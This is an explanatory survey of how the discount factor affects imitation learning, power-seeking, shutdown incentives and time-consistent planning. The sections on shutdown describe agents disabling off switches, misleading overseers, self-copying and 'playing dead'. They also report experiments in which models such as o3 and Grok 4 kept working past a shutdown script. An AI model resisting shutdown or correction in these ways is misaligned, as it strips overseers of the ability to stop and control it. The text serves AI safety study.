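A deliberately wrong discount factor can even be useful for imitation. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on four small grid tasks in which the expert's γ was 0.99. They gave two standard algorithms varying amounts of expert data and counted the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the expert. The best γ was below 0.99 for both algorithms at every amount of data. Choosing γ by cross-validation over 20 candidate values, which does not require knowing the expert's γ, produced policies almost as good as those from the best candidate.

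They explain the benefit with Jiang and colleagues' argument that a lower γ leaves fewer policies to choose between, but that argument is weaker when the reward is unknown. Any policy is optimal at every γ, even 0, if the reward is 1 for each action it takes and 0 for every other action. A lower γ therefore rules out no policies unless something else restricts the rewards, so the experiments are better evidence for the benefit than the theorem is.

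Lowering γ can also hurt performance. *Offline Imitation Learning by Controlling the Effective Planning Horizon* (Ahn, Shim and Lee, 2024) studies algorithms that imitate an expert by matching how often it visits each state and takes each action there. The algorithms learn from one expert run and a larger set of mixed-quality recordings. On a simulated hopping robot, two existing algorithms did steadily worse as γ fell. The paper attributes this to the algorithms comparing visits discounted by γ with expert data in which every time step counted equally. In a toy problem where the expert chose one action 60% of the time, this comparison recovered the 60% only at γ = 0.5.

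Ahn and colleagues corrected the mismatch by changing how the algorithm samples its starting states. On a simulated running robot, the corrected version performed well at every γ from 0.6 to 0.99. They note that this experiment had too much data for the choice of γ to make a clear difference, so the result is stronger evidence that the correction works than that a low γ helps.

Successful imitation is weak evidence that the inferred reward is right. Xu and colleagues scored actions, and each of their policies used the inferred reward with the γ used to infer it. A team that took only the reward and trained a new agent on it with γ = 0.99 would reintroduce the mismatch, and the new agent might no longer act like the expert.

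## How the horizon changes the incentive to gain power and resist shutdown

A reward function seldom rewards money, influence or survival directly, whether engineers write it or infer it from behaviour. An agent may seek these anyway because they help it earn more reward later, and the discount factor γ determines how much that later reward is worth now.

Suppose an agent can give up 10 points now to gain something that brings in 1 extra point on every step from the next one onwards. This could be a faster computer, a contract that binds its later self, or a way to stop people from switching it off. With a discount factor of γ, the extra points are worth γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals γ/(1−γ). The trade is worthwhile only if this exceeds 10, which requires γ to be above 10/11, or about 0.909. At γ = 0.9 the extra points are worth 9, so the optimal policy does not make the trade. At γ = 0.99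 they are worth 99, so it does.

The value of staying on depends even more steeply on γ. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step while it runs and nothing after it is shut down, and its operators have a 1% chance of shutting it down at each step. The agent can give up some points once to disable the off switch.

| γ | Later rewards if the switch works | Later rewards if the agent disables it | Most the agent would pay |
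|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 9 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 49.3 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 90 | 999 | 909 |

Suppose an agent can disable its off switch, and its operators take 100 steps on average to shut it down. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the agent's horizon ten times longer, but the agent will then give up sixty times as much reward to disable the switch, because at γ = 0.9 it gives almost no weight to rewards 100 steps away. If disabling the switch loses the agent 5 points, engineers who test it at γ = 0.9 will see it leave the switch alone. If they then raise γ to 0.99 and change nothing else, the optimal policy disables the switch.

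### Measuring power

These examples use one known reward. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what optimal policies tend to do across many possible rewards. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V*(s, γ) is the return of the best policy starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E is the average over a range of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the one reward that the agent can no longer influence. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the rest into a weighted average per step, so that a longer horizon does not automatically mean more power.

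Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state with no exit has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in the better one, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two rewards. Neither value depends on γ.

Other states gain or lose power as the horizon changes. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can stay where it is or visit a neighbouring state that it must leave after one step. The starting state's POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 at γ = 0 to 7/12 at γ = 1. It falls because a very short-sighted agent needs only one good next step, while a patient agent can benefit from a better neighbour only every other step.

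### Results for every discount factor

Turner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, having more options gives an agent more power for most reward functions. "Most" here means that if you reassign any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the reassignments support the claim as oppose it.

Their main example has two rooms, each with two places to go. The agent can stay in either place in the right-hand room, but in only one place in the left-hand room. The right-hand room therefore offers a copy of every route through the left-hand room, plus one more. If some reward function makes the left-hand room better, swapping the rewards of matching states makes the right-hand room better. So when the same rewards are reassigned among the states, at least half of the assignments that favour one room favour the right-hand one.

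For every γ from 0 to 1, this argument shows that the right-hand room tends to have more POWER and that entering it tends to be optimal. But the tendency can vanish at γ = 0, where the agent compares only the rewards of the two possible next states. If those rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be higher.

The conditions are hard to meet because the larger set of options must contain a step-by-step copy of the smaller one, with the same timing. They are not met, for example, when an off switch acts immediately but a set of attractive options lies at the end of a long corridor.

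### Results for long horizons

At γ = 1, Turner and colleagues judge policies by average reward per step, so only the state or cycle where the agent ends up matters. The conditions for their results then become much easier to meet. They prove that optimal policies tend not to end up in any particular state when there are other states where the agent could stay. The agent cannot leave a shutdown state, so it can only avoid ending up there by never entering it.

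They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, keeping its rules but ignoring its usual score. If a ghost catches the player, the game stops in a single final state, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other states and cycles. So for most reward functions, the policy with the highest average reward avoids immediate death.

Turner and colleagues show that POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave the corresponding question about optimal actions to future work, but Blackwell's theorem partly answers it. Each reward function has a threshold for γ above which its optimal policies also maximise average reward. Because a reward function has only finitely many reassignments, there is a highest threshold among them, and the shutdown result carries over when γ is above it, ties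 aside. As earlier examples showed, such thresholds can be extremely close to 1.

The tendency can be strong well below that threshold. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives a small example where one route has a single continuation and the other has two. If rewards are distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, the route with one continuation is optimal for a fraction (3 − γ)/6 of reward functions, which falls from 1/2 at γ = 0 to 1/3 at γ = 1.

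The same calculation applies to an agent that can either enter a shutdown state now or walk down a corridor that leads to nine final states and stay in the best one. If the corridor takes d steps, staying on is optimal for a fraction 1/2 + 0.4γ^d of reward functions.

| γ | Staying on is optimal, 1-step corridor | Staying on is optimal, 20-step corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 55% |
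| 0.99 | 90% | 83% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% |

A low discount factor γ removes most of an agent's tendency to resist shutdown when the benefits of staying on are far in the future, but little of it when they come soon.

In this calculation shutdown has its own random reward, so some agents prefer to be off. The agent in the opening example earned 1 point on every step before shutdown and nothing after it, so it prefers to stay on at every γ above 0. The horizon determines only how much reward it will give up to stay on.

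### A different kind of power

Suppose an agent at a junction can stay there or move to a lobby or a fork. The lobby leads to four small rooms, which all open onto the same final room. The fork leads to two final rooms, and the agent can stay in either. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the states have these values:

| State | States the agent can be in next | POWER at γ = 0 | POWER at γ = 1 |
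|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 3 (including the junction) | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Lobby | 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Fork | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The lobby has the most power at γ = 0 because it offers the most choices for the next step, but the least at γ = 1 because all those choices lead to the same place. At γ = 1 the junction has the most power, since the agent can still settle there or in any of the three final rooms.

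Turner proves both patterns more generally. At γ = 0, the most power-seeking action leads to the state with the most possible next states. This assumes that actions are deterministic in the current state and in those the agent can move to, and that all rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution. At γ = 1, if the agent can stay put, no other action gives it more power, because it can still reach everything it could reach by moving and delay doesn't reduce the value of later rewards.

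If an agent can reach every state from every other, POWER at γ = 1 is the same everywhere. A perfectly patient agent then has no power to gain or lose, because it can undo any move. For an agent with a shorter horizon, position matters even when every move can be undone. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. This limit is 10% of the range at γ = 0.9 and 1% at γ = 0.99.

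Shortening the horizon can change the kind of power an agent seeks without removing the incentive to seek it. A patient agent has most reason to avoid irreversible losses, such as shutdown. A less patient one may give up long-run options for something that widens its choices over the next few steps, such as cash or a password. At γ = 0 even this incentive disappears, because wider choices in the future can only increase later rewards, which the agent ignores.

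Having more power is not always optimal, either. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where, at γ = 1, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3. With random rewards, the second action is optimal twice as often, because gaining the extra power is usually a detour. Turner gives another example at γ = 0.12, with rewards skewed towards high values, where the optimal path goes through the less powerful state more often.

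### Paying to influence the off switch

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) reaches a related conclusion without averaging over rewards. He looks for agents that shut down when someone presses a button, do not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. His third theorem concerns a trained agent's preferences. He scores how well the agent achieves its goals at each step, so ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ means a score of 6, then 2, and shutdown at the third step.

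The theorem has five premises:

- *Option Set Independence*: the agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available.
- *Pareto Indifference*: the agent is indifferent between two histories with the same score at every step and the same time of shutdown.
- *Completeness*: given any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent. With exact indifference, any small improvement to one of them settles the choice.
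- *Transitivity*: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Patience*: the agent would give up e points at an early step to gain ke points at a later one, and would refuse e extra points early if they cost it le points later.

An agent with an ordinary discount factor γ will give up reward now for reward d steps later if each point it gives up brings in more than 1/γ^d points. Over 20 steps, that threshold is about 8.2 points at γ = 0.9, but only about 1.22 at γ = 0.99.

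Two histories can be identical until the agent is shut down in one and keeps running in the other. By Completeness, the agent prefers one of these histories or is indifferent between them.

If the agent prefers running normally to shutdown, Patience implies that it likes a third history even more, one with e fewer points early on and ke more points later. By Transitivity, it prefers this third history to shutdown, so it would give up e early points to avoid shutdown and collect the later reward. If the agent instead prefers shutdown, Patience implies that it likes running normally better than gaining e points early and losing le points later. By Transitivity, it also prefers shutdown to that trade, so it would give up the e early points to bring about shutdown and avoid the later loss. If the agent is indifferent between running normally and shutdown, both conclusions follow.

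Thornley illustrates the theorem with an agent that discovers facts. He argues that, to be reasonably useful, the agent should prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first. Suppose it also doesn't care whether shutdown comes immediately or after a step in which it finds nothing. It then prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩, so it would give up 50 facts now to delay shutdown by one step. Even an agent with γ = 0.5 has these preferences, because it values 101 facts one step later at 50.5 facts now. At γ = 0.9, it would give up as many as 90 facts.

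Under the theorem, a patient agent can prefer shutdown to survival. For example, an agent that loses a point on every step until shutdown would give up as many as 9 points at γ = 0.9, and as many as 99 at γ = 0.99, to have someone press the button now rather than never. Greater patience increases how much reward an agent will give up to get the outcome it prefers, whether that is shutdown or survival. The theorem does not establish whether the agent will ever find a way to influence the button without giving up more than that.

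### Impatience costs usefulness

Thornley considers making agents impatient by giving them less reward for facts they discover later. He calls this promising, but argues that an agent with any patience has some incentive to influence the shutdown button, and that one with no patience would seem to us to be "flailing wildly".

If the agent can earn at most 1 point per step and gets nothing after shutdown, it will never give up more than γ/(1−γ) points to stay on. At γ = 0.9 that is 9 points, so the agent won't interfere with the button if every way of doing so loses it more than that. But it will also refuse the useful investment at the start of this section, which requires giving up 10 points and returns 1 point per step. Lowering γ rules out both sabotage and useful work that require giving up many points, but sabotage that loses only 1 point may remain worthwhile. Thornley says the key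 question is whether people can ensure that interfering always loses the agent more points than it is willing to give up.

Engineers could instead train the agent to dislike interfering with the button, but Thornley doubts they could be confident of the result. An agent trained not to block the button might still mislead the person about to press it, or make copies of itself that ignore the button. Patience increases this risk because a patient agent will sacrifice more to find a way to avoid shutdown that its training did not cover.

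The agent's dislike of causing harm might also be too weak. A one-off penalty of 1,000 points outweighs a gain of 1 point per step at γ = 0.99, where the gain is worth 99 points, but not at γ = 0.9995, where it is worth 1,999. If the agent instead counts the harm on every step for which it lasts, a longer horizon increases the total penalty along with the gain.

Another way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to give up Completeness. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an attempt by Cullen and colleagues to train agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. In small grid worlds, their agents collect coins efficiently within each possible lifespan but choose at random between a short life and a long one. Thorstad objects that this also makes the agents less useful. If pressing a button extends a two-step game to five steps, the agent still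 chooses the short game about half the time, however many coins the longer game offers.

### Counting reward functions

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that Turner and colleagues' proofs, which he does not dispute, provide little support for the fear that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity. POWER is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and an agent could seek it to help people. Money is useful for most human goals too, but most people do not rob banks, because they also care about others and the law.

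He also considers engineers replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does something like counting sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. With 99 states in Dreamland and nine final states outside, the best state to stay in at γ = 1 is in Dreamland for 92% of random reward functions.

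If that prediction is right, engineers could make agents safe by adding Dreamland. It seems more realistic that the prediction is wrong, because a capable agent would recognize that the sheep-counting states are all much alike. The number of states would then be a poor guide to the agent's preferences, and the fact that shutdown is one state among thousands would prove little. This weakens any attempt to read the theorems as probabilities.

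Thorstad's other objection is to reassigning rewards. A person might value helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a robber's values, but this does not mean the person could easily have become a robber. Training, like upbringing, makes some values much more likely than others. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but suspect it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

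These objections apply at every γ. They do not affect the calculations about a particular agent that gains 1 point for each step it runs, because those calculations do not count reward functions. The theorems cannot establish whether a trained system will value continued operation in that way.

### When people ask the agent to stop

Thorstad's reply to Thornley, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, concentrates on the first theorem, that an agent that prefers the shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed. One of the theorem's premises is that the agent cares only about the consequences of interfering with the button, not about the act itself.

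Thorstad compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may lead to something bad, so an agent that cares about the outcome may now prefer shutdown. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also object to ignoring the request, whatever the consequences. Neither response requires perfect alignment, which Thorstad illustrates by noting that his dog sometimes disobeys him but would never eat him.

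This objection does not refute the theorem about patience, because the theorem doesn't assume that the agent is indifferent to interfering. An agent can count disobedience as a loss in its score for the step when it disobeys and still satisfy all five premises. But the objection can change which half of the theorem applies. If a request convinces the agent that continuing would cause lasting harm, patience makes it willing to give up more to shut down, rather than to avoid shutdown. Thornley also counts causing the button press as a failure. Thorstad drops the requirement that the agent not cause the press, since people should want an agent to shut down if it is about to cause a catastrophe.

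How a long horizon affects an agent's response to a shutdown request depends largely on what the agent believes and values at the time. A long horizon makes a trustworthy agent more willing to accept a large immediate loss to prevent lasting harm, but it also makes an agent with bad values more willing to accept losses to keep running.

### Optimal and trained policies

Turner and colleagues caution that trained policies are rarely optimal, and they show how this can change which state gives an agent more power. In their example, an agent in the left state can easily reach either of two final states. An agent in the right state can reach three, but two of them each require finding a single correct action among an astronomical number. An optimal agent has more POWER in the right state, 3/4 against 2/3. An agent that has not found those two actions gets only 1/2 there, so the left state gives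 it more power in practice.

In 2023, Krakovna and Kramar tried to make the theory reflect training more closely. As Thorstad describes their model, training determines how the agent behaves in the states it visits but does not determine the rewards of other states. The agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. It then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or move to an unfamiliar state.

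Whenever shutdown is optimal under a learned reward function, swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of a state the agent can keep returning to makes shutdown suboptimal, provided the discount factor γ is high enough. If there are many such states, shutdown is optimal for only a small share of the possible reward functions.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these reward functions are equally likely. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. His objection weakens the numerical conclusion, but experiments are needed to show how well a model's respect for shutdown requests carries over to new situations. The theoretical model also assumes that the agent acts optimally for whatever reward it has learned, and that its γ is high. A trained network may not act optimally, and its training objective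 does not guarantee a high γ.

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) note in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* that an objective can encourage shutdown by discounting the future heavily (a low γ). They prove that if every policy within ε of the best return shuts down within N steps on average, then in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best return shuts down within N + 1 steps. The result excludes policies that "play dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but has an exit. Adding such a state can be an arbitrarily small change to the environment, yet it can make an agent that used to shut down stay on indefinitely.

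A low γ also makes a near-optimal score less informative about what an agent does later. At γ = 0.9, rewards after the first 100 steps carry about 0.003% of the total weight. A policy can therefore have a near-optimal score, measured from the first step, and still do nearly anything after step 100, including resist shutdown.

Some language models resist shutdown in experiments, but differences in a model's behavior between prompts cannot be an effect of γ_train, which is the same for every prompt. Thorstad discusses a test in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) still managed to continue in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate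 fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A stronger instruction, giving shutdown priority over everything else, reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%.

The models had a task to finish and no stated reason to stop, so their behaviour may have resulted more from how they handled conflicting instructions than from any drive to survive.

To isolate the effect of the horizon, researchers would have to train otherwise identical agents at several values of γ, let each one give up reward to disable its off switch, and record the most it gives up. For the task at the start of this section, the theory predicts that this amount will rise from about 0.8 points at γ = 0.9 to about 50 at γ = 0.99. If it rose much less, the trained agents would not be using the horizon in their training objective as an optimal policy would.

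## When an agent's discounting makes it reverse its own plans

The mismatches discussed so far are between two discount factors, such as the one used in training and the one an evaluator has in mind. Two parties with different factors may never agree on what is best, but each can stick to its own view. A single agent can also make a plan and then prefer something else when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

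Offered 100 points now or 110 points one step later, an agent with γ = 0.9 values the later reward at 99 points and takes the 100. An agent with γ = 0.99 values it at 108.9 points and waits. If both rewards are 30 steps further away, each agent multiplies both values by its own γ³⁰, which leaves their order unchanged. The two agents therefore choose differently at every distance, but neither reverses its own choice as the rewards get closer.

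### A reversal, step by step

Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, where the weights are 1/(1+t), the values of the same two rewards change like this as they come closer:

| Steps until the 100 points | Value of the 100 | Value of the 110 | Preferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.23 | 3.44 | 110 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| 8 | 11.11 | 11 | 100 |
| 0 | 100 | 55 | 100 |

At the start, the agent plans to wait for the 110 points. Twenty-two steps later, it prefers the 100 even though it has learned nothing new. This is a preference reversal. Lattimore and Hutter cite a similar finding in people, many of whom prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but $100 today to $110 tomorrow.

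The reversal happens because the effect of one more step of delay on a reward's value depends on how far away that step is. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) notes that under these weights, an extra step multiplies a reward's value by 1/2 if the wait starts now, but by 10/11 if it starts in nine steps. Waiting for the 110 points instead of taking 100 is worthwhile only when this factor is above 100/110, which is also 10/11. With exponential discounting, the factor is γ at every distance.

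A trader could exploit such an agent. Suppose the agent holds a claim to 100 points at step 30. At step 0 it would give the trader up to 0.21 points to exchange this claim for 110 points at step 31, and at step 30 it would give up to 45 points to change back. It would then hold its original claim, minus the points it gave the trader in both exchanges. A trader could not exploit two agents with different fixed discount factors this way. Those agents can both gain by trading with each other, because one cares more about early rewards and the other more about late ones.

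The survey answers are weaker evidence of reversal than they look. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* points out that most experiments ask both questions on the same day. Someone who would take $100 today over a larger sum in a week, but would wait the extra week if both payments were a year away, has not reversed anything and may still choose to wait when the year is up. To predict a reversal, one must also assume that next year the person will choose between "now" and "in a week" as they do today. Experiments that questioned the same people again later found that this assumption often fails, and that many of those who changed their minds had shown no hyperbolic pattern in their first answers. Likewise, a single questionnaire can show that a language model's answers look hyperbolic, but not that the model would abandon a plan.

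### Which weights are time-consistent

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Robert Strotz (1955) works out when a person who keeps reconsidering a plan will go on confirming it. He separates two reasons for giving a future pleasure a particular weight. Champagne on 26 September may matter because that is someone's birthday, or because of how far away the date is. A weight based on the date itself stays the same as the date approaches, but one based on distance can change and lead the person to revise the plan.

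Strotz's consumer has a fixed stock to use up over time. The best way to divide it between two dates depends on the relative weights the consumer gives them, so in 1957 the consumer will keep to a plan made in 1956 for 1957 and 1958 only if the ratio between those two years' weights is still the same. If a date's weight depends only on how far away it is, the ratio stays the same for every pair of dates only under exponential discounting, γ^t, where each extra unit of delay shrinks the weight by the same proportion.

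The result concerns consistency, not patience. An agent with γ = 0.5 is extremely short-sighted and never reverses a plan.

Lattimore and Hutter drop the assumption that the agent uses the same function of distance throughout its life. Write d^k_t for the weight that the agent, at step k, gives to a reward at step t. They prove that its discounting is time-consistent exactly when, for every k, there is a positive number α_k such that

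d^k_t = α_k · d^1_t for every t from k onwards.

In words, each later set of weights must be a rescaling of the first, which never changes the ranking of plans. The converse can be proved by constructing, for any departure from this rule, a task in which the agent reverses its plan. In the example, the weight of step 31 divided by that of step 30 is 31/32 when the agent plans and 1/2 when it acts. The agent therefore reverses its plan whenever the earlier reward divided by the later one is between 1/2 and 31/32, as 100/110 is.

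Strotz's result follows as a special case. If the weights depend only on how far in the future a reward is, consistent planning requires that moving forward one step multiply them all by the same constant, so they must be powers of a single number.

Many other discount schedules are also time-consistent. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, describe power discounting, which gives a reward at step t the weight t^(−β), with β above 1, no matter when the agent evaluates it. The agent therefore never reverses a plan, but it becomes more far-sighted with age. For β = 2, its effective horizon is about 100 steps at step 100 and about 1,000 at step 1,000. Even the weights 1/(1+t) are consistent if t always counts from the agent's first step, but restarting the count at every step causes plan reversals.

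### Changing γ at deployment

Switching from γ_train to another discount factor can make an agent reverse its plans, even though neither factor would do so if kept fixed. Suppose an agent that plans with γ = 0.99 can give up 1 point now for an option. Ten steps later, the option lets it choose between 1 point immediately and 5 points after another 20 steps. The agent accepts because it plans to wait for the 5 points, which are worth 3.70 to it now. If its operators lower γ to 0.9 before step 10, it takes the single point instead. Discounted from the start at 0.99, the episode is then worth −0.10, so the agent would have done better to refuse the option.

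A discount schedule that the agent knows in advance does not make it reverse its plans if each factor is tied to a fixed time step. For example, an agent might multiply by 0.9 for each of the first ten steps and by 0.99 for each step after that, and take both into account from the beginning. The weights it later gives to future rewards are its original weights multiplied by a constant, so its preferences among plans stay the same. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* analyses the inconsistent case, in which each step has its own γ and the agent applies it to the entire future, so that it pursues a different objective at every step.

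Deployment involves this kind of switch only if the system still plans with an explicit γ. If people judge a trained network at a γ_judge different from γ_train, they disagree with its policy just as the agents with γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 disagree with each other, but this disagreement doesn't make the policy abandon its own plans.

### Fixed lifetimes and rolling horizons

Whether an agent with a hard cut-off is time-consistent depends on whether the cut-off moves. With a fixed lifetime, each date keeps its weight of 1 or 0 as time passes, so the agent is time-consistent. With a rolling horizon of H steps, a reward just beyond the horizon has weight 0 now and weight 1 one step later. The agent is time-inconsistent because rescaling all the weights by a common factor can't turn a 0 into a 1.

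Lattimore and Hutter give an example of how badly this can turn out. At each step, an agent can take an exit or move on. The first exit gives a reward of 1/2, the second 2/3, the third 3/4, and so on. Moving on gives no reward, and the agent can collect only one of the exit rewards.

With H = 2, the agent compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and moves on, planning to take the 2/3. At the next step it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and moves on again. It never takes an exit, so it receives nothing, even though its plan at every step would earn something.

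A longer rolling horizon does not help. With H = 1,000, the best exit in view is always the last one, 999 steps ahead, so the agent never reaches it. An agent with H = 1 does better than either, because it sees only the present exit and takes its reward of 1/2.

With a fixed lifetime of ten steps, the agent takes the tenth exit and receives a reward of 10/11. An exponential discounter also stops, because each extra step of waiting adds less reward while the discount per step stays the same. At γ = 0.9 it takes the third exit, and at γ = 0.99 the ninth and tenth exits tie for best.

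Lattimore and Hutter observe that game-playing programs with a rolling horizon rarely seem to fail seriously in this way, presumably because few games keep offering a slightly better reward for waiting.

### Agents trained on episodes and run without an end

A training episode of fixed length works like a fixed lifetime. Suppose an agent learns the exit task in ten-step episodes, each starting at a random exit, and can see how many steps are left. The best policy is to move on until the last step and then take the exit.

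If the same agent then runs on a task that never ends, its behavior depends on the clock. If the clock counts down once, the agent takes an exit at the last step, as in training. If the software always shows ten steps left, or resets the clock before it runs out, the agent acts as though its lifetime had just begun. It then effectively has a rolling horizon, so it keeps moving on and never takes an exit.

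An agent without a clock has to use one rule for the whole episode. A rule of always moving on would have earned nothing in training, so training would discourage it. For the agent to postpone endlessly in a deployment with no end, its behaviour must therefore also depend on how much time it appears to have left, and something must keep renewing that time while the task keeps rewarding delay.

When a planner looks a fixed distance ahead and replans at every step, its horizon moves forward with each step. For a language-model agent, the nearest equivalent might be software that grants a new budget of turns each session while the job carries over. If the model had learned to use most of its budget before submitting, it could keep putting off the submission. This failure is inferred from the theory and has not been observed. The risk would be lower if the software displayed the budget for the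 whole job, because that total would not reset each session.

### What a small inconsistency costs

Rounding errors make almost any computed discount slightly inconsistent, so it matters whether a small departure can cause a large loss. Lattimore and Hutter measure the loss from the standpoint of the first step, as the value of the best plan minus the value of what the agent actually does, with both values using the first step's weights. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that

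loss ≤ ε + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_{t−1}.

Here Δ_k is the difference between the agent's weights at step k and at step k + 1, summed over all dates from k + 1 onwards, and t is the step after which no policy can earn more than ε, measured by the first step's weights. If the weights barely change from one step to the next, the loss is small. The bound cannot be much improved in general, because in some tasks the loss almost reaches it.

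They apply it to a planner that discounts exponentially but can look only N steps ahead. For γ = 0.99, the bound works out as follows:

| Steps the planner looks ahead | Largest possible loss | Share of the most any policy can earn |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.65 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.004% |

The share is γ^N, the weight of the first reward beyond the planner's horizon. A rolling horizon is therefore nearly harmless when discounting makes this weight negligible, and most harmful when rewards enter the horizon at full weight, as in the exit task.

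For a single switch from 0.99 to 0.9 at step s, the bound is 90 × 0.99^s. At s = 0 this gives 90, the same limit as for an agent trained at 0.9 and judged at 0.99. At s = 500 it is only 0.59, because the bound measures loss only as valued from the first step, where rewards that late are heavily discounted. People who are still using the system at step 500, and who judge from there at 0.99, could lose as much as 90.

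### Mixtures of discount factors

Inconsistent weights can arise even if nobody chooses them. Suppose a system serves two people equally, one who discounts at 0.5 per step and one who discounts at 0.99, so it multiplies a reward t steps away by the average of 0.5^t and 0.99^t. If it can have 1 point now or 1.2 points a step later, it values the later reward at 1.2 × 0.745 = 0.894 and takes the 1 point. If both rewards are 30 steps further away, it values them at 0.370 and 0.439 and prefers to wait. Neither person would switch like this, because the impatient one would take the earlier reward in both cases and the patient one would wait in both.

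The average changes because the impatient person's weights fade faster. After 30 steps of delay they have almost vanished, and the patient person decides alone. As the next table shows, the factor for one more step of delay rises with distance, as it does under hyperbolic discounting:

| Steps until the earlier reward | γ = 0.9 | Weights 1/(1+t) | Average of 0.5^t and 0.99^t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.745 |
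| 1 | 0.9 | 0.667 | 0.826 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.890 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.909 | 0.989 |
| 30 | 0.9 | 0.969 | 0.990 |

The system prefers to wait for the 1.2 points when its discount factor is above 0.833, which is already the case when the earlier reward is two steps away.

Jackson and Yariv proved that averaging exponential discounters with different discount factors always produces this bias towards the present. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2016) extends the result to people who discount hyperbolically. If the group's members can be ranked by how quickly their impatience declines over time horizons, impatience under the group's average discounting declines faster than it does for the lowest-ranked member.

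A single agent can also have a mixture of discount factors because it is unsure which is right. If γ is the probability of surviving each step and the agent does not know the hazard, averaging over the possible hazards gives weights that fall hyperbolically for some distributions, including one that Sozou studied and Anchugina and colleagues describe. This uncertainty need not make the agent reverse its plan. An agent that starts with the weights 1/(1+t) for this reason and survives 30 steps has evidence that the hazard is low. If it updates its beliefs, one more step of delay multiplies a reward by 31/32, as it expected at the start, and it still waits for the 110 points. It reverses its plan only if it forgets the evidence and returns to its original uncertainty at every step.

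Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows that mixing two objectives can produce endless postponement without any cut-off. An agent chooses between work and play at each step. Play earns 0.5 points, which it discounts at 0.5, and work earns 0.3 points, which it discounts at 0.9. Adding the two values gives:

| Plan | Value at the start |
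|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. The next day it faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that no choice of weights removes the problem in general. If the components can have different discount factors and the combined reward depends only on the current state and action, a combined objective cannot satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice, stay time-consistent, and be indifferent between two options whenever all its components are. Meeting all these conditions would require the combined discount factor to equal each component's, which is impossible when they differ.

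The agent can keep to its plan by storing only one extra number per objective, the objective's current weight. Each weight is multiplied by its objective's discount factor at every step, so after one step play counts for 0.5 and work for 0.9. Working from then on is worth 2.70 and playing once more before working is worth 2.68, so the agent starts working as planned.

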